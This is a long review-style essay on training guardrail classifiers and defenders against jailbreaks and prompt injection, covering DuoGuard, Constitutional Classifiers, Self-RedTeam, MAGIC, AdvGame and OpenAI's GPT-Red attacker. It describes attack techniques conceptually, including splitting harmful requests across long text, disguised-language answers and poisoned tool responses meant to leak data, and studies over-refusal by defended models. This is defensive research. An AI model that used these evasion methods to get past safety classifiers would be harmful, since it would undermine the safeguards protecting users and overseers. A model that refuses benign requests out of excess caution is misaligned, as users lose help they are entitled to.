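A chatbot needs a filter for much the same reason as an inbox. Its developers train it to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks get past that training, so many developers add a guardrail classifier, another name for the guard models in the first section. It is usually much smaller than the chatbot and labels text safe or unsafe. (Self-RedTeam, one model that both attacks and defends, and GPT-Red, a separate attacker that hardens other models against prompt injection, instead try to improve the model that answers.)

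Labelled examples of unsafe text are scarce, especially outside English, so developers generate more. They can ask an ordinary language model to write the examples, or they can train a generator to fool the classifier. Training a generator takes more resources, so it is worthwhile only if it produces better data.

### How DuoGuard trains

In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator this way to build DuoGuard, a classifier for English, French, German and Spanish. They started with about 2.06 million labelled texts ("seeds") from public collections. The generator is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that does not tend to refuse requests.

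For each seed, the generator writes eight new texts in a chosen language. It gets one prompt for safe seeds and another for unsafe ones, so that each new text should keep its seed's label. The current classifier then labels the new texts. Deng and colleagues add the ones it gets wrong to the training data and retrain the classifier from scratch on the enlarged set.

The generator learns from the same results through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one in each pair more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred text is one that fooled the classifier, and the other is usually one that did not. The improved generator then writes the next round of texts.

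This scheme could easily teach the classifier wrong labels. If the generator turns an unsafe seed into something harmless and the classifier correctly calls it safe, the scheme would count that answer as an error. Bao and colleagues' image detector got worse for a similar reason when its forger stopped making real edits. To prevent this, Deng and colleagues use the version of the generator from before any attack training to rate how harmful each text is, from 1 to 5, and discard texts whose rating does not fit the label. They report no comparison between its ratings and those of the attack-trained version, which would have directly tested same-model transfer.

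DuoGuard is a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. It doesn't use the generator's weights, so any benefit comes from the training data the generator produces. The generator also writes safe texts and learns to make them look unsafe. This gives the classifier difficult examples of both safe and unsafe text, whereas most attackers in the earlier sections supplied only attacks.

### The game and its equilibrium

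Write x̃ for a generated text, y for its label, p_θ for the classifier and p_φ for the generator. The objective is

min over p_θ, max over p_φ of E[−log p_θ(y|x̃)] − β · KL(p_φ ‖ p_ref).

The first term is the classifier's error on generated texts, which the generator is trained to raise and the classifier is trained to lower. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the generator according to how far it has moved from its starting point, p_ref.

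Against a fixed classifier, the best generator for a seed x is

p_φ(x̃|x, y) ∝ p_ref(x̃|x, y) · p_θ(y|x̃)^(−1/β).

This is the reinforcement-learning formula from the first section, with the classifier's error as the reward. Suppose two texts are initially equally likely, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. With β = 1, the second text becomes three times as likely as the first.

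The classifier's best response is to give each text the probability that it came from an unsafe seed, given how often the generator produces it from seeds of each kind. This is the GAN discriminator's optimum with "safe" and "unsafe" in place of "real" and "fake". Like the discriminator's optimum, it is ideal only for this generator's versions of these seeds, so Deng and colleagues go too far when they say that at equilibrium the classifier does its best to detect all possible harmful inputs.

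Their theorem states that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by moving alone. It also states that, for a suitable β, alternating best responses converge to the equilibrium, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least a constant factor per cycle. The proof assumes that the number of possible texts, N, is finite, that the classifier never gives either label a probability below some γ, and that every possible text makes up at least a share α of the generator's output. Like the GAN theory, it also assumes that both players can change their strategies directly. Convergence also requires

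4 / (αβδ · γ^(1+1/β)) < 1,

where δ is a lower bound on the constant that makes the generator's probabilities sum to 1.

Deng and colleagues note that a large enough β meets this condition, but their assumptions imply that β must exceed 8N, where N is the number of possible texts. With two labels, γ is at most 1/2. The share α is at most 1/N, and δ is at most (1−γ)^(−1/β), so the left side is at least 8N/β. With β that large, the penalty would leave the generator almost unchanged by training. Deng and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their experiments, so the convergence theorem does not apply to the system they trained, and the case for DuoGuard depends on its test results.

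### How much comes from the seed data

DuoGuard's average F1 score on six English benchmarks was 74.9%, compared with 63.4% for LlamaGuard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard model. DuoGuard's averages in the other three languages were between 71.9% and 73.9%. It took 16 milliseconds per input, compared with LlamaGuard's 59.

Nearly two thirds of the English lead comes from one benchmark, RTP-LX, where DuoGuard scored 91.7% and LlamaGuard 48.5%. DuoGuard was also about 16 points ahead on both ToxicChat and BeaverTails, but its seeds included the training portions of both. LlamaGuard did better on OpenAI's moderation set (79.0% to 70.8%) and on XSTest (88.4% to 82.3%), which includes many harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

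Deng and colleagues also measured performance after each round. The classifier trained on seeds alone did much better in English than in French, German or Spanish. One round of generated data substantially improved performance in those three languages, and after a second round performance was similar in all four.

The generator had not trained on any preference pairs before it wrote the first round of texts, so the large initial gain cannot come from attack training. The mix of languages is a simpler explanation. English made up 81% of the seeds but only 13% of the first round's generated data. French data had a similar effect without a generator. When Deng and colleagues added French seeds to English ones, F1 on a French version of OpenAI's test rose from 51.3% to 65.2%.

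The seeds probably explain most of the English result too. Deng and colleagues used DuoGuard's full training data to train another classifier from the same base model as the 1-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 3. The new classifier scored 75.7% in English, compared with 45.2% for LlamaGuard. The training data clearly matters a lot, but the notable gains from generated texts were in the other languages. To isolate the value of attack training, Deng and colleagues would have needed a second round of texts from the untrained generator.

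Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to this comparison in *CHILLGuard*, which adapted the method to Chinese. They first trained a classifier on 405,007 seeds alone. They then trained one on the seeds plus rewrites from an untrained generator, and another on the seeds plus rewrites from a generator trained to fool the classifier. The trained generator's rewrites replaced the untrained generator's, so the two enlarged sets should be similar in size. The table gives F1 scores for three sizes of classifier.

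| Training data | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 63.80% | 79.89% | 78.87% |
| Seeds and untrained generator | 77.43% | 85.46% | 84.42% |
| Seeds and generator trained with standard DPO | 72.57% | 88.45% | 88.85% |
| Seeds and generator trained with modified DPO | 82.72% | 89.43% | 89.77% |

Rewrites from the untrained generator added between 5 and 14 points. Training the generator with standard DPO added another 3 to 4 points for the two larger classifiers, but the smallest did almost 5 points worse than with the untrained generator's rewrites. Yu and colleagues also modified DPO to focus on pairs that were hard for the generator to tell apart, and this version added 4 to 5 points at all three sizes.

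This is reasonable evidence that attack training can improve the data. Its main weakness is that the test set came from the same data pipeline as the seeds, so familiarity with that pipeline's style may raise scores. On six sets of Chinese prompts, five of them from other sources, the largest CHILLGuard averaged 77.1%, compared with 67.2% for the best rival. But Yu and colleagues did not compare the generators on those five sets, so it is unclear whether the extra 4 to 5 points would appear there.

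### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a strong defence without training an attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits content that explains school chemistry but not content about buying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers in each category, and software translates, paraphrases and disguises them. The researchers also prompt such a model to write new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, but they never reward it for succeeding.

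They train two classifiers on the results and a large pool of harmless text. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got more than five with full detail.

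The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which makes the result much less impressive.

Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with many more examples of permitted content, aimed at chemical weapons. In an automated test, the chatbot blocked 95% of attacks with this version and 14% without it. Refusals on 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and running costs rose by 23.7%. The test was a good held-out test because it included 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the data augmentation. However, the researchers assembled the attacks themselves, and the contest participants never tried to break this version.

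At a fixed false positive rate, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers caught more attacks when trained on more data, and generally also when that data was disguised in more ways. A larger Claude model that was only prompted to classify, even with 32 examples, blocked fewer attacks and refused more ordinary conversations than the smaller, specially trained classifiers.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text, or get the chatbot to answer in disguised language that only someone who had seen the request would understand. Both tricks also made the chatbot less capable. Two such attacks lowered one Claude model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

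The first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing kind of input classifier could do this without special training, so the improvement came from the added context and required no new attack data.

To cut costs, they then added a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations while it writes. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores. The two classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than either alone.

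In the next table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got usable answers to more than five of eight target questions. "Refusals" is the share of real traffic that each system blocked.

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
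| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The later system clearly uses less compute, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the vulnerability counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, and one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the contest rules changed. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own rebuilt version of the old design already had a rate of 0.073%.

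No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that automated attacks could improve the training data further, so a trained attacker might still help, although these classifiers became robust and efficient without one.

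### Kinds of jailbreak left out of training

A classifier trained on generated attacks must also detect jailbreaks that its generator never produced. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) sorted human-written jailbreaks by strategy, such as playing a character or claiming special privileges. They trained a BERT classifier on all but one type and tested it on the omitted type. It caught between 92% and 100% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks, compared with 98% when trained on every type.

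These figures are encouraging, but the types were fairly similar. Three of the five belong to the same broad family, so similar types remained in the training data. The lowest score, 92%, was for appeals to ethics, the most distinct type. A separate model assigned most of the type labels with a little over 80% accuracy, so the training set probably still contained some jailbreaks of the type meant to be excluded.

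In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) got much worse results with a wider range of attacks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the internal activations of five open models. Probes trained on every method were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. They then withheld each of the ten most successful methods from training in turn. Accuracy on the withheld method was often below the 50% expected from guessing, and the averages were mostly under 70%. The exception was a Mistral model with little safety training.

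A probe can do worse than guessing if a feature that predicts success in one kind of attack predicts failure in another. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal mechanisms. But their data contained only attacks, and their probes predicted which ones would succeed. A detector only has to distinguish attacks from benign prompts, which may be easier. Fomin's classifiers, described in the first section, did this fairly well on withheld datasets. Cunningham and colleagues' probe missed only about 1.4% of attacks by people whose work was not in the training data, although those people may have used familiar methods.

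Detectors can also be tested on attacks that appeared after their training data was collected. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

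Piet and colleagues' remedy was to retrain the detector each week on its own labels for the new prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% without retraining. Retraining on human labels did no better. But when the first human-labelled set covered one week instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% at a 1% false positive rate, slightly less than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never retrained.

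Self-labelling works when new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the current detector to recognise most of them. That may happen less often in practice than in the study's data, where about 3,000 of the jailbreaks were samples from 76 templates, drawn according to how popular each template was on a website at the time. The study also assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it, so it measures changes in which jailbreaks are popular more than deliberate evasion.

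Piet and colleagues then tested the detector on two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, neither of which was in the dataset. These attacks search for text that breaks a model's refusals, and they often produce odd-looking strings. The detector had been retrained on nine months of human-written jailbreaks, but it caught only 10% of successful AutoDAN attacks and 14% of successful GCG attacks.

Piet and colleagues' "active monitor", a different kind of detector, did better. When a prompt leads to a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, and checks how many kinds of harmful answer result. Without any training on labelled jailbreaks, it caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a false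 positive rate of 1%. It is slower, and less accurate on familiar attacks, but unfamiliar wording affects it less because it tests what a prompt does.

### Retraining after a new jailbreak appears

In 2024, jailbreak defence looked unsolved even for a single forbidden subject. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop a language model from helping anyone make a bomb. They found that safety training, training on attacks, and classifiers on inputs and outputs were all inadequate. Their own classifier, designed for this subject, beat the existing defences in some respects, but attackers could still break it.

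Sharma and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, reported more hopeful results a few months later, but by a different standard. Wang and colleagues wanted a model that never gives the forbidden help, so they counted a single successful attack as failure. The Anthropic contests tested whether one strategy could unlock most of a set of questions. A defence that fails the first test can still pass the second, and that may be enough if a would-be weapon maker needs many correct answers in a row.

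*Rapid Response* (2024) proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and update the defence after seeing a few examples, rather than try to block every jailbreak in advance. Its most successful method fine-tunes a guard model on the observed jailbreaks and many generated variations of them. This substantially reduced the success of attacks, whether or not they resembled the examples, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests. The generated variations were important for stopping new attempts when there were few examples.

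The generator's task is easier here than in DuoGuard. An attacker has already found the new weakness, so the generator only has to produce enough variations for the classifier to learn the general pattern. But someone first has to notice the new jailbreak. A detector that relies on its own labels cannot do this reliably, because it will label any jailbreak it misses as benign and then train on that mistake.

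## Self-RedTeam, one model that both attacks and defends

Most of the systems so far keep the attacker and the detector in separate networks. Self-RedTeam (Liu et al., ICML 2026) uses one set of weights for both roles. A language model writes jailbreaks, answers them, and learns from both. If learning to attack helps a model recognise attacks, the benefit should appear here, because the model can use what it learns as an attacker when it defends.

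Self-RedTeam is the closest the research comes to same-model transfer, but it falls short because the model also practises defending, with feedback on every reply. Self-play produces a more robust defender than training on a fixed set of prompts, though nobody seems to have tested whether practice at attacking is the reason.

### How a round works

Each round begins with a seed, a plainly worded request from a public collection called WildJailbreak. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half benign. Half of each kind go to the defender unchanged. The rest go to the model in its attacker role, with instructions to turn harmful seeds into stealthier requests for the same thing and benign seeds into requests that look suspicious but are still innocent.

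The same model then receives the prompt, without the seed, and replies as the defender. In both roles, it first writes reasoning that is hidden from the other role.

A separate judge model, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gets a reward for a harmless reply and a penalty for a harmful one. It gets a second reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and a penalty for doing the opposite. The attacker's rewards are the defender's with the sign reversed. If each reward or penalty has size 1, the totals are as follows.

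| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Both roles also earn a reward for following the required format, and the attacker earns another when its rewrite gets the same harmful-or-benign label as the seed. This last reward makes Self-RedTeam an unusually favourable case for the idea that attacking teaches detection. Like DuoGuard's generator, the attacker has to write benign prompts that resemble attacks, so it gets some practice with both terms of the ratio a(x)/b(x).

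Training makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely. Liu and colleagues compute the average separately for each role:

A_norm = (A − mean of A in that role) / (standard deviation of A in that role),

where A is the reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. Suppose the attacker is winning, with an average of +1 against the defender's −1. The pooled average would be 0, so a weak attack that scored +0.5 would count as good and a strong defence that scored −0.5 would count as bad. Separate averages fix both errors. Liu and colleagues found this step critical for getting one model to learn from opposite rewards.

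Training only on the game can make the model worse at ordinary conversation, so the main version of Self-RedTeam also trains on 30,000 ordinary requests, with answers and reasoning from the original model.

### A guarantee that blanket refusal satisfies

Liu and colleagues motivate the design with a theorem about an idealised game in which the defender tries to raise a score and the attacker tries to lower it. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt.

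The proof assumes that a plain refusal never scores below 0. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt at equilibrium. The attacker could hold the defender's score at −1 by sending that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium score can be no higher than −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything. Since it would gain by changing only its own strategy, this is not an equilibrium.

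Because the proof relies on blanket refusal, the theorem doesn't distinguish a defender that can tell harmful prompts from benign ones from a defender that refuses everything. The latter can be part of an equilibrium if the attacker sends only prompts for which refusal is the best reply, which is why the benign seeds matter so much in practice. The proof also treats the attacker and defender as independent strategies, so it gives no reason to put them in one network.

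Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object in *MAGIC* that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. A defender that sampled its replies at random could sometimes give an unsafe one, as long as its good replies kept the average at zero or above. Their own theorem uses a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must reply as well as it can to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends, so every reply it might give is safe. Neither theorem guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge about theirs.

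### Self-play compared with defender-only training

The main comparison is with defender-only training, in which the model only practises defending against a fixed set of prompts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without restrictions. The disguised benign prompts come from WildJailbreak and are phrased to look harmful. The last column gives the length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model on ordinary instructions.

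| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Disguised benign prompts answered | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender-only | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender-only with supervised data | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play with supervised data | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

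Self-play nearly halves attack success on WildJailbreak relative to defender-only training. Adding supervised data shrinks this lead from 24 points to 13 and eliminates it on DAN. A developer would want the version with supervised data, since the version without it loses much of its conversational ability. WildJailbreak also supplied the training seeds, so self-play keeps its lead only on the test that is closer to the training data.

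However, attack success on WildJailbreak was lower with self-play for all five models that Liu and colleagues trained, with and without supervised data. Protection against less familiar attacks varies more. On attacks that refine a single prompt over many attempts, self-play with supervised data cut the 14-billion-parameter model's failure rate from 21.8% to 10.8%. But when Wen and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on attacks spread over several messages, the attacks' success rate fell only from 94.9% to 89.9%.

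### Refusing an attack and recognising it

Attack success can fall even if the model gets no better at recognising attacks. The model may refuse more requests of all kinds, or misread a disguised request and harmlessly answer a different question. A model can also recognise an attack and comply anyway.

The rewards encourage caution. Let q be the probability that a prompt is harmful, given what the defender can tell from it, and suppose that answering a harmful prompt always causes harm. With the totals in the first table, refusing earns 2q on average and answering earns 2 − 4q, so refusing earns more when q is above 1/3. Half the training prompts are harmful, so this threshold corresponds to a(x)/b(x) = 1/2. If only 1% of real users' prompts were attacks, a prompt at that threshold would have about a 0.5% chance of being an attack. Recognizing attacks means estimating q well, but whether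 the model refuses also depends on the threshold it uses.

Liu and colleagues report each model's results at only one level of caution, which makes it hard to separate better detection from extra caution. We can roughly estimate the effect of caution if we assume that each model refuses prompts whose suspicion score exceeds a threshold, that the scores of harmful and benign prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, and that every failed attack was refused. The defender-only model refused 1.7% of the disguised benign prompts, and the self-play model refused 4.5%. If the defender-only model lowered its threshold until it also refused 4.5%, its attack success rate would fall from 51% to about 35%. The self-play model's rate was 27%, so on these assumptions about two thirds of its advantage could come from extra caution.

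For the versions with supervised data, the same adjustment would bring the defender-only model to about 35%, slightly better than self-play's 37%, so the whole advantage could come from caution. This calculation is only suggestive, because refusal rates this low depend on a handful of prompts and real scores may not follow bell curves. On XSTest's more simply worded benign prompts, the self-play model answered about as many as the defender-only model, at 96 to 97%, so any extra caution is limited to prompts that look like attacks. Testing the models at several thresholds would settle whether caution explains the advantage.

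One Llama result is a clearer example of safety through refusal. Without the private reasoning step, self-play cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama-3.1-8B to 2.4%, the lowest for any version of that model, but the model then refused 47% of the disguised benign prompts.

It is possible to measure the two abilities separately. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) counts an attack as a full success only if it both breaks the model and escapes a detector:

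eASR = ASR · (1 − TPR),

where ASR is the attack success rate and TPR is the share of attacks the detector catches. By this formula, adding a detector that catches 63% of attacks to the untrained Qwen model would reduce successful, undetected attacks from 74% to 27%. That matches self-play without changing any of the model's replies.

A model's activations may also contain information that is missing from its replies. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) tests the hypothesis that the internal pattern of an ordinary refusal persists under unfamiliar jailbreaks, and trains a detector on that pattern without any jailbreak examples. If the hypothesis is right, the refusal pattern can appear in a model's activations even when the model complies with an attack.

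### Did the changing opponent help?

Self-play gives the model practice at attacking, but it also differs from defender-only training in other ways. Judging from Liu and colleagues' description of their data, the defender-only model never saw rewritten prompts, which make up the hardest tests. Self-play also had 50% more training examples and an opponent that kept changing. Any of these differences could help a defender that had never learned to attack.

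Wen and colleagues separated some of these factors in MAGIC, where the attacker and defender have separate weights, so the defender gets no practice at attacking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B as a defender in three ways: on plain harmful requests with no attacker, against a frozen attacker that had already learned to rewrite prompts, and against an attacker that kept learning.

| Opponent | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Disguised benign prompts answered | XSTest benign prompts answered |
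|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained defender | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Learning attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

When trained without an attacker, the defender answered almost every XSTest prompt but refused half of the disguised benign prompts, apparently because it had learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. Training against a frozen attacker largely fixed this without raising attack success. Most of the improvement in telling harmful disguised prompts from benign ones therefore came from training the defender on disguised prompts, rather than from training the attacker.

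Training against the learning attacker made the defender less cautious, so more attacks succeeded but unnecessary refusals fell greatly. By the bell-curve calculation, the defender trained against the frozen attacker would let through about 25% of attacks if it refused equally few disguised benign prompts, compared with the 20% that the learning attacker's defender let through. The benefit is real but modest, and it did not require the attacker and defender to share weights.

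Other studies also found that a changing opponent helps. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained a separate attacker and defender in AdvGame. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 69.6% for the original model to 16.6% after training against an attacker that learned only the output format, and to 8.5% against one that also learned to attack. Changing the judge had a larger effect. Attack success was 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing pairs.

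*AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a study of AI agents, reports a cleaner comparison. It trained one defender against a frozen attacker and another against an evolving one, and both attackers generated new tasks throughout training. The defender with the evolving attacker still did better on every reported measure.

### Shared or separate weights

Wen and colleagues argue that opposite goals pull shared weights in conflicting directions. Paulus and colleagues add that training for one role can affect the other, and might produce an attacker that refuses to attack. They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted "will necessarily be unsafe" as a defender. "Necessarily" seems too strong, since a model might write attacks under one set of instructions and refuse under another. But such a model clearly gives an adversary more to exploit.

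Behaviour does seem to cross between the two roles, though here it went from defending to attacking. In its attacker role, Llama-3.1-8B refused 25% of the requests to rewrite a prompt, while the Qwen models refused about 0.1% or fewer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the original Llama's tendency to refuse too much, but that can't be the whole explanation. They also trained an "abliterated" Llama, a version altered to remove its refusals. Before self-play, it gave a safe reply to only 1.4% of one set of toxic requests, yet afterwards it refused 7% of the rewriting requests as an attacker. It probably learned to refuse as a defender and carried the habit into attacking through the shared weights.

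Liu and colleagues used a single model for Self-RedTeam to save memory and to see whether a model could find and correct its own blind spots. They did not train a version with separate weights for the attacker and defender.

The nearest substitute is a variant of AdvGame that uses a similar training algorithm but gives the attacker and defender separate weights. Its defender, built from Qwen2.5-7B, let through 22.3% of WildJailbreak's attacks, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam in the same tests. But it also refused 6.4% of disguised benign prompts, while Self-RedTeam refused 1.6%. By the bell-curve calculation, Self-RedTeam would let through about 20% of attacks if it also refused 6.4% of those prompts, so the two seem about equally good at telling attacks from benign prompts. The variant's Llama defender let through only 1.5% of attacks but refused more than half of the disguised benign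 prompts.

Even in this comparison, the two systems differ in more than their weights, because they also use different judges and rewards. Paulus and colleagues avoided exactly opposite rewards because an attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. Their attacker wins by getting the defender to answer a harmful request or refuse a benign one.

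A clear practical advantage of keeping the models separate is that the attacker can be larger than the defender. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter defender against attackers of two sizes. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 21.2% of the time after training with the 14-billion-parameter attacker and 31.7% after training with the 7-billion-parameter one. The defender trained with the larger attacker also answered fewer disguised benign prompts (88.8% instead of 95.6%), so it may again have become more cautious rather than better at recognizing attacks.

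### The attacker that nobody tested as a defender

Liu and colleagues trained an attacker-only version of the model against a fixed defender. Scoring that version as a defender would have directly tested whether learning to attack makes the same model better at defending, but they report no such score in the main results or in the ablations for all five models. They did study its attacks in detail and found that 86% relied mainly on one tactic.

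Related work doesn't seem to fill the gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained several attackers but scored them only on their attacks. Their results do suggest that attack training teaches a model something about getting past a defender, beyond making it willing to attack. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with its refusals removed succeeded on 25.5% of a set of harmful requests against GPT-4.1, using one message per attempt, while the same base model after attack training succeeded on 79.5%. Whether the trained model could use what it learned to spot attacks remains untested.

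*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) also has one model play both attacker and defender, in a word game called Adversarial Taboo. After three rounds of self-play and training, the model did better on reasoning benchmarks. This is evidence that adversarial practice can improve other abilities, but the model practised both roles, and the benchmarks did not measure attack detection.

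Other researchers combine the two sides through "purple-teaming", a form of data transfer that *PIPETTE* (2026) describes as collecting a trained attacker's successful attacks and using them to train a defender. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), for example, reports that after fine-tuning on generated attacks, a Granite model caught 99% of a collected set of attacks, up from 36%. False alarms rose from 8 to 26 out of 400 benign items. The fine-tuned model was much less well protected against new attacks. When the researchers attacked it again, between 34% and 76% of their attempts succeeded, down from 100% before fine-tuning.

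A fair test of the attacker-only model would ask it whether each prompt is an attack, rather than measure how often it refuses. Attack training may make a model refuse less often, so a model that recognises attacks well could still look like a poor defender. The test would also need to compare the model's answers with those of the original model and of a matched control that had been shown the same attacks.

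Self-play allows a similar control. Researchers could save every prompt from a Self-RedTeam run and use them, in the same order, to train a second copy of the starting model only as a defender. Both copies would face the same attacks and get the same amount of defensive practice. If the copy that also learned to attack were better at separating harmful from benign prompts across a range of thresholds, its practice at attacking would be the likely reason.

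## GPT-Red, a separate attacker trained to harden other models

OpenAI trains its production models on a strong attacker's prompts at a very large scale, but those models do not practise attacking. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a separate model, also called GPT-Red, to find prompt injections, and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection much better than OpenAI's earlier models, and a smaller controlled experiment suggests that training the attacker was part of the reason. But the paper does not report how well GPT-Red itself detects or resists attacks.

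### What the attacker can see and change

An AI agent calls tools, such as a web search or an email reader, and reads what they return, which is where indirect prompt injections appear. For these, GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files during the defender's task, but not the user's instructions or the tool itself. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will alter, and it has a goal, such as leaking simulated private data or running untrusted code. In a direct injection, it writes a message meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's.

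Software and judge models check each attack, and any attack that breaks the rules gets no reward. Without these checks, GPT-Red could win by editing things no real adversary could reach, and defenders would train on impossible attacks.

GPT-Red can try out an attack before submitting it. It saves a draft to a file, and a tool inserts the draft into the defender's task and runs the defender. The tool then returns the result, with feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can revise the draft or write a program that tests many variations, but only the final version counts. Using a frozen attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that revising attacks in sequence worked better than making independent attempts with the same number of queries, especially when there were many queries.

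The feedback sometimes includes everything the defender did, and often includes the probabilities it gave to its tokens. Few real attackers would know that much, so the extra information is an advantage if the aim is to find weaknesses before they do.

### Rewards and opponents

The attacker earns a reward if its final attack stays within the rules and achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's original task, so it can't do well by abandoning every task that looks suspicious. But it could score well without detecting attacks, by ignoring all instructions in tool responses, whether malicious or harmless.

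In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, which encourages the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each defender against the other eight. These attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual defenders.

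GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 production model, which makes it the largest published run of its kind devoted to safety.

GPT-Red is a very strong attacker. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from a 2025 public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it had no queries and better when it had them, and GPT-Red did best. InternetUA reports in *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026) that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. OpenAI has kept the model in-house because it works too well to release, according to Constantin's *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026).

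### Trained and frozen attackers compared

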